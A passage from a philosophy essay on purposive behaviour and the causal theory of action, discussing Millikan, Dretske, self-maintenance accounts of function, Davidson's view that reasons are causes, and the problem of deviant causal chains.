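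Bauer describes another defence, which Millikan has often used. Millikan is proposing a theoretically useful definition of "function", not trying to capture what people ordinarily mean by the word, just as chemists who identified water with H₂O weren't reporting what people meant by "water". An odd result in an imaginary case therefore doesn't refute her definition.

This reply seems good for Swampman's heart, because it matters very little whether a doctor who examined him would be right to use the word "function". It is less convincing for his reaching. If someone gave him vinegar, he would spit it out and ask for water, and we could predict this by supposing that he was thirsty. It is hard to believe that he has no purpose merely because of how his body came to exist.

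### What learning might add

Fred Dretske thought natural selection was not enough for purposeful action, but learning could be. Bauer quotes his discussion of a plant whose flowers change colour. Botanists say the plant does this to attract pollinators. Dretske disagreed, because the plant would change colour whether or not any pollinators came.

Selection might explain why there are so many plants of this kind, but Dretske did not think it explained why this plant behaves as it does. Elliott Sober illustrates the difference with a school that admits only children who can read. The admissions policy explains why everyone in the classroom can read, but not why Ann, one of the pupils, can read, since that depends on who taught her.

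In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske identified behaviour with the process in which an inner state causes a bodily movement, rather than with the movement itself. The triggering cause of the behaviour explains why the inner state occurred just now. The structuring cause explains why that state produces this movement and not some other. Suppose a terrorist wires a bomb to the ignition of a general's car. The general triggers the explosion when he turns the key, but the terrorist's wiring is the structuring cause, because it explains why turning the key now sets off a bomb when it used to start the engine.

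Learning can set up a causal connection, as the terrorist did. Suppose a jay eats a monarch butterfly, which is poisonous, and vomits. The jay's brain already had a visual state that tended to occur when a monarch was in view. Because of that correlation, the bad experience connects the state to turning away. From then on, Dretske says, the state has the function of indicating monarchs. If the jay turns away from a harmless butterfly that looks like a monarch, the mistake is the jay's own, not a designer's.

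Godfrey-Smith points out that the jay's case fits Wright's original formula well, since the visual state controls the jay's movements because of what it indicates. But the case doesn't meet the requirement of ancestors, because the jay's state is not a copy of earlier states that did the same job. The restriction that excludes the rock in the stream may therefore exclude individual learning too. Millikan can reply that the capacity to learn has ancestors, and that what the jay learns gets its function from that capacity.

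Dretske argues that the content of a belief can help explain a movement. He contrasts this with a soprano whose singing shatters a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the glass would have broken just the same if they had meant something else, or nothing. If beliefs worked this way, they would move the body only through their electrical and chemical properties. But in the jay's case, Dretske says, what the visual state indicated is part of the reason that it came to control the wings.

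I think Dretske's account is an advance, but it explains less than it may seem to. The meaning of the jay's visual state helps to explain why the jay is the sort of bird that avoids monarchs. But when the jay turns away at noon today, that state acts through its physical properties, and it would have had the same effect if a surgeon had connected it to the movement. What the state indicated in the past helps to explain only why the connection exists. Dretske would not be troubled by this, because he thought that reasons explain how behaviour is structured and not what triggers it. But someone who asks why the woman reached just then may want the trigger explained too.

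Dretske's account also fits habits better than most human action. If a guest tells the woman that there is water in the blue jug, she may act on that belief once and never again. No reward connected that belief to that movement. She learned about jugs, water and the colour blue on other occasions, so Dretske can explain where the elements of her belief came from, but he still needs to explain how their combination leads her to do the sensible thing the first time.

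### Candles, hurricanes and bacteria

On some accounts, Swampman's heart has a function simply because it keeps Swampman alive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) describes a resurgence of these "organizational" accounts. On these accounts, a part has a function if what it does helps maintain the organism's complex organisation, and thereby helps keep the part itself in existence. The heart, for example, circulates oxygen that its own cells need. This is close to Wright's idea, except that the heart is there because of what it does within a single lifetime.

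A candle flame also keeps itself going. Its heat vaporises the wax and keeps the vapour hot enough to burn. The hot air rises, which draws in fresh oxygen and carries away the waste gases. Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno, who gave a well-known version of the account in 2009, deny that the flame's parts have functions. For parts to have functions, they require a self-maintaining system to produce distinct structures that help maintain it in different ways, as an animal's heart and kidneys do, and a flame produces no such structures.

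A hurricane is a harder test. Warm seawater evaporates, rises and condenses, which releases heat. The heated air rises further, the pressure at the centre falls, and faster winds blow in over the sea and pick up more water. The storm also seems to have parts that depend on each other. The eyewall, the ring of cloud around the eye, carries air upwards, and the winds near the surface supply the moisture. Mossio and colleagues could say that the eyewall is only a region of moving air, whereas an artery is a structure that the body builds and which then channels blood. But the eyewall also channels air to some extent, and it isn't obvious where to draw the line.

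A clearer difference between a hurricane and a living thing is that a hurricane does not act to avoid danger. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde say that an agent must be an individual that marks itself off from its surroundings, be a source of its own activity, and regulate its dealings with its surroundings according to a norm. In the simplest case, that norm comes from what the agent needs to survive. A hurricane that moves over land loses its supply of warm water and dissipates, but nothing in it detects the coast and turns it back out to sea. Its winds even weaken it by stirring up cold water from below. An earthquake does not even maintain itself as a hurricane does, since it uses up the strain that drives it.

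The bacterium *E. coli* does more to maintain itself. It swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles, and sets off in a random new direction. Its receptors in effect compare the concentration of certain chemicals now with the concentration a few seconds ago. If the concentration is rising, the bacterium puts off its next tumble, so it drifts towards food without steering. It then uses the food to rebuild the receptors and motors that got it there.

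A bacterium can also go wrong while its receptors work as they always do. In 1969, Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food. It goes wrong in doing so because it needs food. We can say this without knowing about its ancestors, since a bacterium that lightning had made five minutes ago would need food too.

James's doubt also applies here. Someone could say that the bacterium will merely fall apart, and that only an onlooker would call this a failure. The defender can answer that the bacterium, unlike a lineage, acts to prevent this. Its need for food is connected, though imperfectly, to how it behaves.

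Reproduction is more of a problem for the self-maintenance account. Many salmon swim up a river, spawn and die, so the journey does not maintain the salmon that makes it. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno later replied that the self-maintaining system can include parents and offspring. That may be right, but the account then depends on lineages, which it had seemed not to need.

### What biologists mean by a goal

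In 1958, the biologist Colin Pittendrigh coined the word "teleonomy" so that his colleagues could talk about goal-directed organisms without seeming to endorse Aristotle's final causes. According to Hennig's *Teleonomy* (2011), people have since used the word in several ways and rarely defined it clearly. Ernst Mayr used it for processes guided by a programme, mainly a genetic one. A salmon's programme exists before the salmon migrates, so its goal doesn't have to act backwards in time. In *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), Okasha thinks this programme is at best a metaphor, because what genes do often depends on conditions around them.

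Okasha distinguishes three debates in which biologists attribute goals. Mayr's work belongs to the oldest, about processes that reliably reach some endpoint, such as a tadpole becoming a frog. Okasha doubts that these processes have much in common. Knowing how a salamander regrows a leg doesn't help us understand how a salmon finds its stream. Perhaps we group them together only because they remind us of someone pursuing a goal. If they do share something, he thinks it is most likely an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the endpoint.

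Students of animal behaviour usually use a more demanding definition, on which behaviour is goal-directed only if it comes from something like a belief and a desire. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two tests. In the first, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then conditions it to dislike the food. If the rat keeps pressing, it is acting from habit. The second test is whether the rat can learn that a different action now produces the food. Dickinson argues that rats pass both tests, while Okasha thinks the second is too strict.

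Clever-looking behaviour is not enough to show that an animal has intentions. The spider *Portia* scans the ground before setting off on a detour and then loses sight of its prey on the way, so it seems to plan its route. But Okasha reports experiments suggesting that it follows a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view. If so, its detours are not good evidence that spiders have intentions.

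Evolutionary biologists also describe functions as if they were animals' goals. A biologist may say that a female rat kills her malformed pups because she knows they won't survive and doesn't want to waste resources on them. This is a claim about why the behaviour evolved, and it may be true even if the rat knows no such thing. Okasha thinks such talk is useful as long as the animal's traits all serve the same end. They don't always do so. When a certain liver fluke infects an ant, the ant climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. This helps the fluke, which needs to get into a sheep, but not the ant.

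The goal of a behaviour can also differ from its function in a healthy animal. Wright's example was plankton that move up and down through the water each day. Because light controls their movement, he took their goal to be a constant level of light. He thought the function of the movement was to keep their oxygen supply steady, since oxygen levels vary with the light, while Okasha thinks it is more likely to be avoiding predators. So we might know exactly why a behaviour evolved without knowing what the animal was trying to do.

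Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, argues that philosophers got the order of explanation wrong when they used machines as the model for organisms, because a machine has a function only by serving some agent's goals. He compares the self-maintenance account with a more recent "ecological" account, which treats agency as observable in how organisms behave. He thinks the self-maintenance account describes well what agents are made of but offers too little on what purposes explain, while the ecological account risks leaving it unclear which things are agents. He proposes that an agent is a system that pursues a particular way of life.

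This proposal fits the salmon well, since dying after spawning is part of a salmon's way of life. But "pursues" already describes purposive behaviour, so the proposal does not reduce purpose to anything else. Nahas would not regard this as a fault, because he thinks explanation by purpose is distinct from causal explanation.

### From a bacterium to a hunger striker

A bacterium has needs, regulates its behaviour in ways that usually meet them, and can fail. No comet or earthquake does any of this, so living things, including both the woman and *E. coli*, do seem to differ from the rest of nature in a way that doesn't depend on having a mind.

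Suppose, though, that she is on hunger strike and refuses her food. If her standard came from what keeps her alive, her refusal would be a failure, like swimming towards a useless chemical, yet by her own standard it is a success. Defenders of self-maintenance sometimes add that habits also maintain themselves, since each repetition makes the next more likely, and that people therefore acquire norms beyond staying alive. But this may be the first meal she has ever refused, in which case she has no habit of refusing food from which the norm could come.

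Millikan's derived functions fit the case better because they give the intention the right aim. If the mechanisms that produce intentions have the function of producing ones that the body carries out, the woman's intention to fast has the function of making her fast, even though fasting does nothing for her survival. But that function depends on what such mechanisms did for her ancestors, and she could learn all of that history without finding a reason to fast. If asked why she was refusing food, she would say that she wanted the government to release some prisoners and believed a hunger strike might persuade it to.

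## Are a person's reasons the causes of what the person does?

The hunger striker's answer gives a desire for the prisoners' release and a belief about how to bring it about. We naturally say that she refused the meal because of this desire and belief, just as we say that the glass fell because of the earthquake. If "because" means the same in both sentences, her reasons caused her refusal. Most philosophers of action now accept that reasons cause actions, but around 1960 many thought this view was confused.

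### The logical connection argument

A. I. Melden's *Free Action* (1961) belonged to a series that Davidson later called a "current of small red books". Sandis writes in *One Fell Swoop* (2015) that its contributors disagreed about much but shared a suspicion of explaining people as if they were mechanisms. R. S. Peters, for example, allowed that some human behaviour has causal explanations and denied only that the reasons people act on are causes.

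Melden discussed a driver who raises his arm. If we ask why, we learn that he is signalling a turn. This answer redescribes what he is doing and makes sense of it by placing it in a setting of roads, rules and other drivers. It does not seem to identify an earlier event that set his arm moving.

The argument that reasons could not also be causes went roughly as follows:

1. A cause must be logically independent of its effect, so we must be able to say what the cause is without mentioning the effect.
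2. We can't say what a desire or an act of will is without mentioning the action that the person desires or wills.
3. So desires and acts of will do not cause those actions.

Cam (1978) notes in *The Logical Connection Argument* that the argument relies on Hume's requirement that a cause and its effect be distinct existences. But that requirement is about the things themselves, and the first premise is about how we describe them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of sunburn. We can't say what a sunburn is without mentioning the sun, but the sun and the burn are still distinct, and the sun causes the burn. We can describe any cause in a way that mentions its effect. If the tremor caused the glass to fall, then "the cause of the fall caused the fall" is true, although it tells us very little.

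A defender of Melden might reply that we can also describe the sunburn as a red patch of skin, whereas a desire to drink is essentially a desire to drink. That may be right, but describing it that way does not imply that any drinking occurs. The woman could want a drink all afternoon and never have one. And a man's fear of stammering can make him stammer, even though we can't describe the fear without mentioning stammering.

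If desire and action were more tightly connected, so that wanting something simply meant being disposed to do whatever one thought would get it, a desire would be like the solubility of sugar. Davidson points out that "it dissolved because it was soluble" still gives some information, since things can dissolve in water for other reasons. He also denies that desires are so simple, because they show in feelings as well as in the actions they explain.

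The logical connection argument therefore fails. Sandis agrees that its negative claim is at best hard to establish, but he finds more promise in the positive idea behind it, that a reason explains an action by making it intelligible. Davidson accepted that reasons make actions intelligible but denied that this is enough to explain them.

### Two reasons for one trip

Davidson set out his own theory in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001). The first of its two claims is that whenever someone acts for a reason, we can find what Davidson calls a primary reason. This is the person's favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and their belief that this action is of that kind.

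The attitude can be a craving, a sense of duty, a taste for loud company or a passing whim, and the person need not think the action worth doing. Davidson imagines a man who has a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint but never believes that he ought to, even when he gives in. We usually mention only half of a primary reason because the other half is obvious. Someone who says she is pulling up weeds because she wants a beautiful lawn does not need to add that she thinks weeding will help.

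The second claim is that the primary reason causes the action. Davidson's main argument for it is that people often have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Larry wants a haircut and believes he can get one at Gus the Barber's. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Suppose he goes only because he wants a haircut. Either desire, with its matching belief, would make sense of his trip, so something else must distinguish the reason he acted on. Davidson's explanation is that only the desire for a haircut, with its matching belief, caused him to go.

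The same point applies to Melden's driver. He is approaching a turn, knows that he ought to signal and how to do it, and raises his arm. All of this could be true even if he were waving to a friend. The setting gives him a reason to raise his arm, but that doesn't make it the reason he raised it. Sandis traces the idea to Carl Hempel, who argued that showing an action to be appropriate does not explain why it happened.

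Anyone who denies that reasons are causes faces what philosophers now call Davidson's challenge, which is to explain what else "because" adds when we say that Larry went because he wanted a haircut. Some reply that his purpose in going is a basic fact, or that it depends on an intention that accompanies the trip without causing it.

Hutto (1999) objects in *A cause for concern* that calling reasons causes does not help us find out which reason someone acted on. That seems true, since Larry's friends can't observe which of his two desires moved him. But Davidson was asking what makes one answer correct, not how we discover it. Lightning or a faulty wire may have started a fire even if an investigator can't tell which.

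People can be wrong about their own reasons. In Davidson's example, you want to save Charles from pain, but you also want him out of the way. You poison him, and you may be mistaken about which motive made you do it. If acting for a reason meant only that the reason made sense of the action, it would be hard to see what your mistake was, since both motives make sense of the poisoning.

Still, this argument by elimination is only as strong as the case against the alternatives. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, thinks some of the alternatives survive it, and defends causalism in another way. People very often do what they have reason to do, and we can predict their actions from their reasons much better than chance. This looks like an enormous coincidence unless reasons cause actions, in which case it is no more surprising than storms following storm clouds.

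This is a good argument, but it supports only the claim that reasons cause actions. Davidson makes the stronger claim that causing an action is what makes something the reason for it. Capraru defends that claim by arguing that any rival account must explain why the relation it proposes is found exactly where causation is. He admits that something else might produce first our reasons and then our actions, as a drop in air pressure produces both a low barometer reading and a storm. That would explain the correlation between reasons and actions even if reasons caused nothing.

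### Laws and triggers

Another objection was that causes involve laws and reasons do not. H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré argued that if a man did something because someone threatened him, it doesn't follow that he would do the same if the circumstances were repeated. On Hume's view, an ordinary causal statement does imply something of this kind.

Davidson replied that there may be a law even if we can't state it, and that it need not be stated in our words for the events. Suppose Tuesday's *Times* reports a hurricane on page 5, and Wednesday's *Tribune* reports a catastrophe on page 13. The first event may have caused the second, but nobody would look for a law connecting events reported on page 5 with events reported on page 13. Davidson thought it only slightly less silly to look for a law connecting hurricanes with catastrophes. A precise law would be stated in the concepts of physics,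 and so might a law covering Larry's trip.

He did not expect anyone to turn our generalisations about reasons into precise laws. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his truism that a man who wants to eat an acorn omelette generally will, if he has the opportunity and no other desire overrides this one. A law about bodies falling in a vacuum also has a condition, but we can check in advance whether there is a vacuum and know what allowance to make if there isn't. By contrast, we often learn that another desire was stronger only when the man eats something else.

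A long-standing desire does not explain why a person acts at a particular time. Larry may have wanted a haircut for weeks before he set off at ten o'clock on Saturday. Davidson compares standing desires to a structural defect that makes a bridge collapse. The defect may have been there for years before some further event, perhaps one nobody identified, brought the bridge down. For the driver, the corresponding event was noticing that his turn was coming up, which need not have felt like much.

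### Why causalists added intentions

In 1963, Davidson thought that saying a man went to church with the intention of pleasing his mother only redescribed his going in terms of his reasons, and did not refer to a further item in his mind. He later gave up this view and came to regard intending as more basic than acting with an intention.

Michael Bratman argued in a 1987 book that desires do not settle what a person will do. A person can want clean teeth, believe that only a dentist can get them clean, and still stay at home for months until they form an intention to go. Intentions also have to be compatible with one another, whereas desires do not. A person can reasonably want to spend Saturday at the barber's and also want to spend it at the beach, but someone who intends to do both needs to think again. Alfred Mele and others have also defended the view that intentions are not just combinations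 of desires and beliefs.

David Velleman called the resulting theory "the standard story of action". Stated as a definition, it says that a movement of someone's body is an intentional action of doing A if and only if:

1. the person wants something and believes that doing A is a way of getting it;
2. this desire and belief cause an intention to do A; and
3. the intention causes the movement, in the right way, and by making the movement the person does A.

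The words "in the right way" are there because an intention could cause the movement by some freakish route. Speaks (2004) points out in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* that Davidson's paper gave only necessary conditions, so he had not claimed that every movement caused by a desire and a belief is intentional.

In this form the theory can be tested. An intentional action that nobody had an intention to perform would refute it, and so would a movement that met all three conditions without being intentional. If people's intentions regularly formed after their movements had begun, those movements would not meet the third condition. The theory also implies that, in the simplest case, Larry would stay at home if he stopped wanting a haircut but still wanted the soda, and would go anyway if he stopped wanting the soda.

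### Are reasons facts?

If a gardener waters her plants at dusk because water evaporates quickly in bright sunshine, her reason seems to be a fact about water. She has to know this fact to act on it, but the fact itself, rather than her knowledge of it, counts in favour of waiting until dusk. Philosophers including Jonathan Dancy and Maria Alvarez conclude that our reasons are not mental states. If they are right, Davidson was wrong to say that a reason is a desire and a belief that cause the action.

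A causalist can say that the gardener's reason is a fact but that her knowledge of it explains what she did. Appealing to what people think seems unavoidable when they make mistakes. When the woman in the kitchen picks up vinegar, thinking it is water, we have to mention what she thought to explain her action, since it isn't a fact that the liquid is water.

Alvarez (2013), in *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*, accepts that such explanations mention beliefs, but argues that even they do not cite mental states. The fact that the woman believed the liquid was water explains her action, and this is a fact about her mind, just as the fact that someone is diabetic is a fact about his body. Dancy goes further and treats the agent's belief as a condition that allows the explanation to work but is not part of what explains the action.

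The causalist can accept most of this. We also explain the broken glass by citing the fact that the table shook, and the shaking still caused the glass to fall. Similarly, the fact that the woman believed something may explain her action while her state of believing it helps cause the action. This gives up Davidson's statement, taken strictly, that reasons are causes, but keeps the claim that an action done for a reason has mental causes.

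Alvarez answers that these causes don't cause actions at all. "Movement" can mean my moving my arm or my arm's moving. My raising my arm is my causing it to rise, so it can't be the same event as the rising. She says that brain states cause the rising, which is only the result of my action.

Alvarez's distinction between an action and its result is a problem for Davidson, who treated them as the same thing. But some causalists don't confuse the two, because they say that the action is the whole process in which the intention causes the arm to rise. This is close to Dretske's view of behaviour. These causalists do have to defend the claim that a person's causing something can consist in the person's intention causing it, but Alvarez's distinction does not show that this claim is false.

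### Why anyone ever gets out of bed

William James described lying in bed on a freezing morning in a room without a fire. He tells himself that he must get up, and the resolution fades. He often then finds that he has got up without further struggle or decision.

Keil (2001), in *How Do We Ever Get Up?*, uses this example to raise a difficulty for every version of the causal theory. Desires, decisions and intentions can all occur without the expected action, because the person may change his mind or be weak-willed, or a nerve may fail. So no mental state seems to be enough to make the body move. We could define the cause as whatever mental event comes immediately before the action, as Thomas Hobbes did when he called the will the last appetite before acting. An action would then always follow the cause, but only because we would not call an event the cause unless an action followed it.

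Keil's solution is that causes in general are not sufficient for their effects. A tremor that would have knocked the glass off the table doesn't do so if someone catches the glass in time. When nobody catches it and it falls, we don't conclude that there was a gap between the tremor and the fall. Keil favours David Lewis's account of causation, on which James's intention needs no extra mental push to cause him to get up. It is enough that he had the intention and got up, and that he would not have got up without the intention.

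Keil says this to defend the claim that mental events cause bodily movements, although he does not think we can define action in terms of such causation. His solution also requires him to reject Davidson's view that a strict law covers every case of causation. Davidson could instead answer the difficulty by saying that a strict law does connect the movement with the intention and everything else going on in the body, but that the law describes them all in physical terms.

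Lewis's simple test has trouble with backup reasons. In one of Capraru's examples, a man goes to the supermarket only because avocados are cheap on Thursdays. If the shop had cancelled the offer, he would have seen from his list that he was running out of yoghurt and gone anyway, so his trip did not depend on his actual reason. Larry's wish for a soda could be a backup reason too. Likewise, an aftershock might have knocked the glass down if the first tremor had not, but the first tremor was still the cause. The test therefore needs refining for earthquakes as well as for people.

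### Acting without thinking

A professional tennis player may begin his return before he is conscious of where the serve is going. Afterwards, he may say that he saw it coming to his forehand and decided to hit it down the line. Carruthers, in *Which actions?*, says that this is false if it means that he consciously saw where the serve was going and then decided how to return it. He thinks that the usual explanation by beliefs and desires also fails for habits, for the detailed movements of everyday skills, and for much of what people do from emotion, such as turning to run from a sudden threat. He denies that people do any of these things for reasons.

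Davidson's partial answer was that purposes, habits and standards shape a long activity such as driving, while a steady flow of information guides its details. The tennis player wants to win the point and intends to return the serve, and this intention may control what he does even if he makes no decision about this particular stroke. What he does need not be intentional under a description that gives the exact angle of his wrist. This answer seems to work for skills and many habits. It is harder to apply to a woman who drives to her old office on her day off, because she intended to go somewhere else.

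Davidson pointed out that emotions such as fear and jealousy often work through desires and beliefs. A claustrophobic man leaves a crowded party because he wants to escape and believes that leaving is the way to do it. When someone kicks a door in anger, the causalist can say that he wanted to kick it and had no further reason. But we should not invent a desire for every movement just to save the theory. It may be better to admit that people sometimes jump back from a snake before any belief or desire could move them.

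If the causalist admits this, the theory can still be true of actions done for reasons. But jumping back from a snake also differs from an earthquake, and that difference must then come from something other than reasons, such as how fear controls the movement or what that control evolved to do.

### How a reason is like a tremor

Davidson held that reasons are causes in the same sense that a tremor is a cause. McGinn calls this the orthodox view in *Are Reasons Causes?* Davidson thought that without a common notion of cause, our picture of the world would split into two separate pictures, one mental and one physical.

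Melden feared that if actions had causes, a person would be the "helpless victim" of whatever happened in him. Davidson replied that this fear assumes somebody is behind every cause, doing the causing. Larry's desire for a haircut does not push him into Gus's shop against his will, the way a crowd might.

According to Davidson, the action differs from other events in the kind of cause it has. Larry's desire and belief show what he saw in going to Gus's, so they justify his going, at least from his own point of view and in a very thin sense. Strain in a rock causes a slip but does not justify it from any point of view. Larry's reason also fits what he did only under some descriptions of it, as with the man who alerted the burglar.

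So Davidson's theory combines an ordinary causal relation with a rational fit between the cause and the action. But both can be present without the person acting for that reason, since a desire might give the person a reason to make a movement and also set it off by accident. In 1963 Davidson hoped that someone could state exactly what more was needed, but ten years later he doubted that anyone could do so without using the notion of intention.

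## What if the right reasons cause the right movement in the wrong way?

Davidson's doubts came from an example in "Freedom to Act" (1973). A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his hold loosens. Davidson adds that the climber may never have chosen to let go, and did not do so intentionally.

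Yet the climber's desire and belief gave him a reason to let go, and they caused his hand to open. If an intentional action were simply a movement caused by such a desire and belief, he would have let go on purpose. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, in which the right mental states cause the right movement or result, but in a way that keeps it from being intentional.

Adding an intention does not solve the problem. In *The Shape of Agency*, Shepherd (2021) retells Alfred Mele's example of a philosopher who intends to knock over a glass to distract a commentator. The intention upsets him, which makes his hand shake uncontrollably and knock the glass over. He did not knock it over on purpose, even though his intention caused it to fall.

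### Failures in the movement and in its consequences

A causal chain can also go wrong after the agent has acted. In an example that Davidson credits to Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone to kill him. He misses by a mile, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. In Roderick Chisholm's example from 1966, a nephew intends to kill his uncle and inherit his fortune. While driving to his uncle's house, he accidentally runs over and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle.

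The gunman fires on purpose and the nephew drives on purpose, but neither kills on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these cases of consequential deviance, because the agent performs a basic action but that action leads to the result in an abnormal way. The climber's case is one of basic deviance. The opening of his hand would have been a basic action if it had come about normally, but it did not, so he does not act at all.

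The cases of the pigs and the nephew show that a person can intend a result, and cause it because of that intention, without bringing it about intentionally. But the gunman still fired in order to kill. The climber is a more serious problem, because his hand did not open in order to rid him of the weight. A movement can therefore have the right mental causes without being an action, so those causes are not enough to distinguish the woman's reach from the glass's fall.

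### Nothing in between

The climber's nervousness comes between his desire and the opening of his hand. Mele therefore suggested that forming an intention must be the proximate cause of what the person does, with nothing in between, which rules out the climber's case.

But nerve signals and muscle contractions always come between an intention and a moving hand. So the requirement must be that the intention directly causes whatever begins the action, such as the first signals to the muscles. A later step can still go wrong. Suppose a calmer climber decides to let go, and his intention directly causes the usual signals down his arm. A trapped nerve blocks them, and the pain makes his hand spring open. His case meets the requirement, but he did not open his hand intentionally. We could also require every later step to be normal, but then we have to say what makes a step normal.

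### A stickier rope

Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and Michael Smith have proposed that the movement must be sensitive to what the agent intends and notices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to the climber. His hand would have opened in the same way if the rope had been stickier, and he would have done nothing different if he had realised that a safety latch fastened the rope to his hips. Someone letting go on purpose would have pulled his fingers free of the sticky rope, or undone the latch.

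This does seem to be an important difference, and we could test for it by changing the rope. But *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (Buckareff, 2025) discusses a case from Peacocke that challenges it. A neurophysiologist can tell from my brain state what I intend to do. On one occasion, he decides to produce in me exactly the motor impulses needed to carry out my intention. If I had intended to open my hand wider, he would have opened it wider. So the movement is very sensitive to my intention, but it does not seem to be my action. Bishop explains this by saying that it is "wholly up to the neurophysiologist" how my body moves.

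Bishop excludes such cases by ruling out chains that pass through a second agent's intentional actions. But a definition of intentional action that mentions someone else's intentional actions is not a reduction. The second agent's involvement may also be the wrong thing to exclude. Buckareff contrasts the neurophysiologist with a reliable prosthesis that enables a person to act by doing the work of damaged pathways in the brain. He thinks that scientists would be like the prosthesis if they had pledged always to help their subject achieve his own goals, whatever they themselves wanted. A device that carried out the subject's intentions only when its designer shared them would be like the neurophysiologist.

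Perhaps, then, the link must be one that would pass on whatever the agent intended. The prosthesis would, but Peacocke's neurophysiologist might not have helped if he had disliked my intention. A causalist can state this condition without mentioning a second agent's actions. Bishop would still object, because he thought my movements would be up to the neurophysiologist even if the man adopted a general policy of matching my intentions.

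### What the intention is about

Markus Schlosser proposed that an intention must cause the movement because of its content, meaning what it is an intention to do. He thought the climber's case does not meet this condition because nervousness has no such content. In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci (2013) replies that the content of the climber's intention does help to explain why his hand opened. If he had intended instead to have a drink after the climb, he would not have become nervous.

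That is true, but it does not explain why his hand did what he intended and not something else. If he had intended to kill the other man by jerking the rope, he would have been just as nervous and his hand would have opened in the same way, so his movement matches his intention only by luck. Schlosser's proposal therefore seems to work if we understand it as another requirement of sensitivity, but then the problem of the neurophysiologist applies to it too.

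McDonnell, in *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains*, appeals to Stephen Yablo's principle that a cause must be proportional to its effect, roughly, neither too specific nor too general. Applied to the climber, this might mean that his desire to be rid of the other man is too specific to count as the cause, because any equally horrible thought would have loosened his hold. But we can imagine a climber whom only this desire would unnerve, and he would not be letting go on purpose either.

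### Guidance

For Frankfurt, what matters is whether a person's movements "as they occur are under the person's guidance", not what happens before them. He called behaviour purposive when some mechanism is ready to compensate for forces that would interfere with it, and whatever explains the interference does not also explain the compensation. The second condition seems to exclude a marble in a bowl, because displacing the marble is also what makes it roll back.

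The mechanism need not make any corrections. Di Nucci quotes Frankfurt's example of a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is happy with its speed and direction, so he never intervenes. The car is still under his guidance because he is prepared and able to intervene. The climber, by contrast, has lost control of his hand.

Frankfurt offered guidance as an alternative to the causal theory, but many causalists have adopted the idea. Kieran Setiya, for example, says that in a basic action the agent's desire "not only causes but continues to guide" the behaviour towards its object. Murray and Henne write in *Introduction to Advances in Experimental Philosophy of Action* that much current work assumes a causal theory of this kind, in which intentions both initiate and guide actions.

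Mele argued that even the coasting driver needs such a mental state, because he would not be satisfied with the car's course unless he wanted or intended it to go that way. Di Nucci answers that the driver may intend only to get home and have no intention about coasting. This is a good objection to causalists who insist that an intentional action must be caused by a mental state about that very action. But if the car drifted towards a ditch, the intention to get home would explain why the driver turned the wheel, so the example does not show that a person can guide something without any relevant mental state.

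It is harder to say what makes guidance the agent's own. A person's pupils widen when the light fades and adjust again if it changes, but the person is not doing this. Frankfurt distinguished guidance by the agent from guidance by a mechanism that we can't identify with the agent. That distinction is right, but it is close to the one we wanted to explain. A causalist can add that the mechanism must get its target from the agent's intention, which rules out the mechanism that controls our pupils. But if the neurophysiologist corrected my hand's movements as they occurred, he would meet this condition too.

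Some actions are also over too quickly for anyone to guide them. A woman who flicks a crumb off the table may be unable to change the flick once it has begun, but she does it on purpose. We could say that she guided the flick by preparing it. But then, contrary to Frankfurt, part of the difference between her and the climber lies in what came before the movement.

### Matching the plan

Nobody can guide a bullet that has left the gun, so the pigs case needs a different solution. David Armstrong proposed that the result must come about roughly as the agent expected in his practical reasoning. The gunman reasoned that pulling the trigger would fire the gun and that the bullet would kill his victim. His reasoning did not include the pigs, just as the nephew's did not include an accident on the way.

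Mele and Paul Moser gave a much more detailed analysis in 1994. In simplified form, it says that a person does something intentionally if and only if:

1. she does it, and her doing it is an action;
2. a plan contained in her intention guides her in doing it;
3. either events do not differ significantly from what her evidence made likely, or she displays a reliable skill; and
4. her way of doing it is a reliable means in the circumstances, and she has reliable control over whether she succeeds.

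The gunman fails the third condition, since he had no reason to expect a stampede and showed no skill. The climber fails the second, but only because his plan does not guide his hand, so that verdict depends on what "guide" means. The first condition also presupposes the difference between acting and merely moving. Bishop has pointed out that some movements are too basic for a person to have a plan for making them.

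In one of Di Nucci's new cases, a gunman plans to hit his victim in the chest, and does so. A bullet-proof vest stops the bullet, but the impact knocks her onto a sharp knife, which kills her. We could add to his plan that the bullet itself must kill her, but there would be further accidents to exclude, and eventually the plan would contain more than any killer has in mind. In another case, Ian shoots at Jen and the bullet takes exactly the path he planned, but only because an invisible superhero catches it halfway and steers it.

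These cases do not seem to refute the full analysis. Ian had no evidence of a superhero, so Jen's death did not come about as he had reason to expect, even though the bullet took the path he planned. But they show how much depends on judging which differences are significant. If the bullet had glanced off a button and still killed Jen, we would probably say that Ian killed her intentionally. Mele and Moser's original wording uses "suitably" five times. Their analysis may well be correct, but it is not obvious that we could apply it without already knowing which actions are intentional.

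### Attention, motor control and what normally happens

Other causalists have turned to psychology. Wayne Wu starts from the "many-many problem". A woman sitting at a table could act on the glass, the jug or the cat, each in many ways. Her intention directs her attention to one target and connects it with one response, which solves the problem. The climber's nervousness makes his hand open without any such connection.

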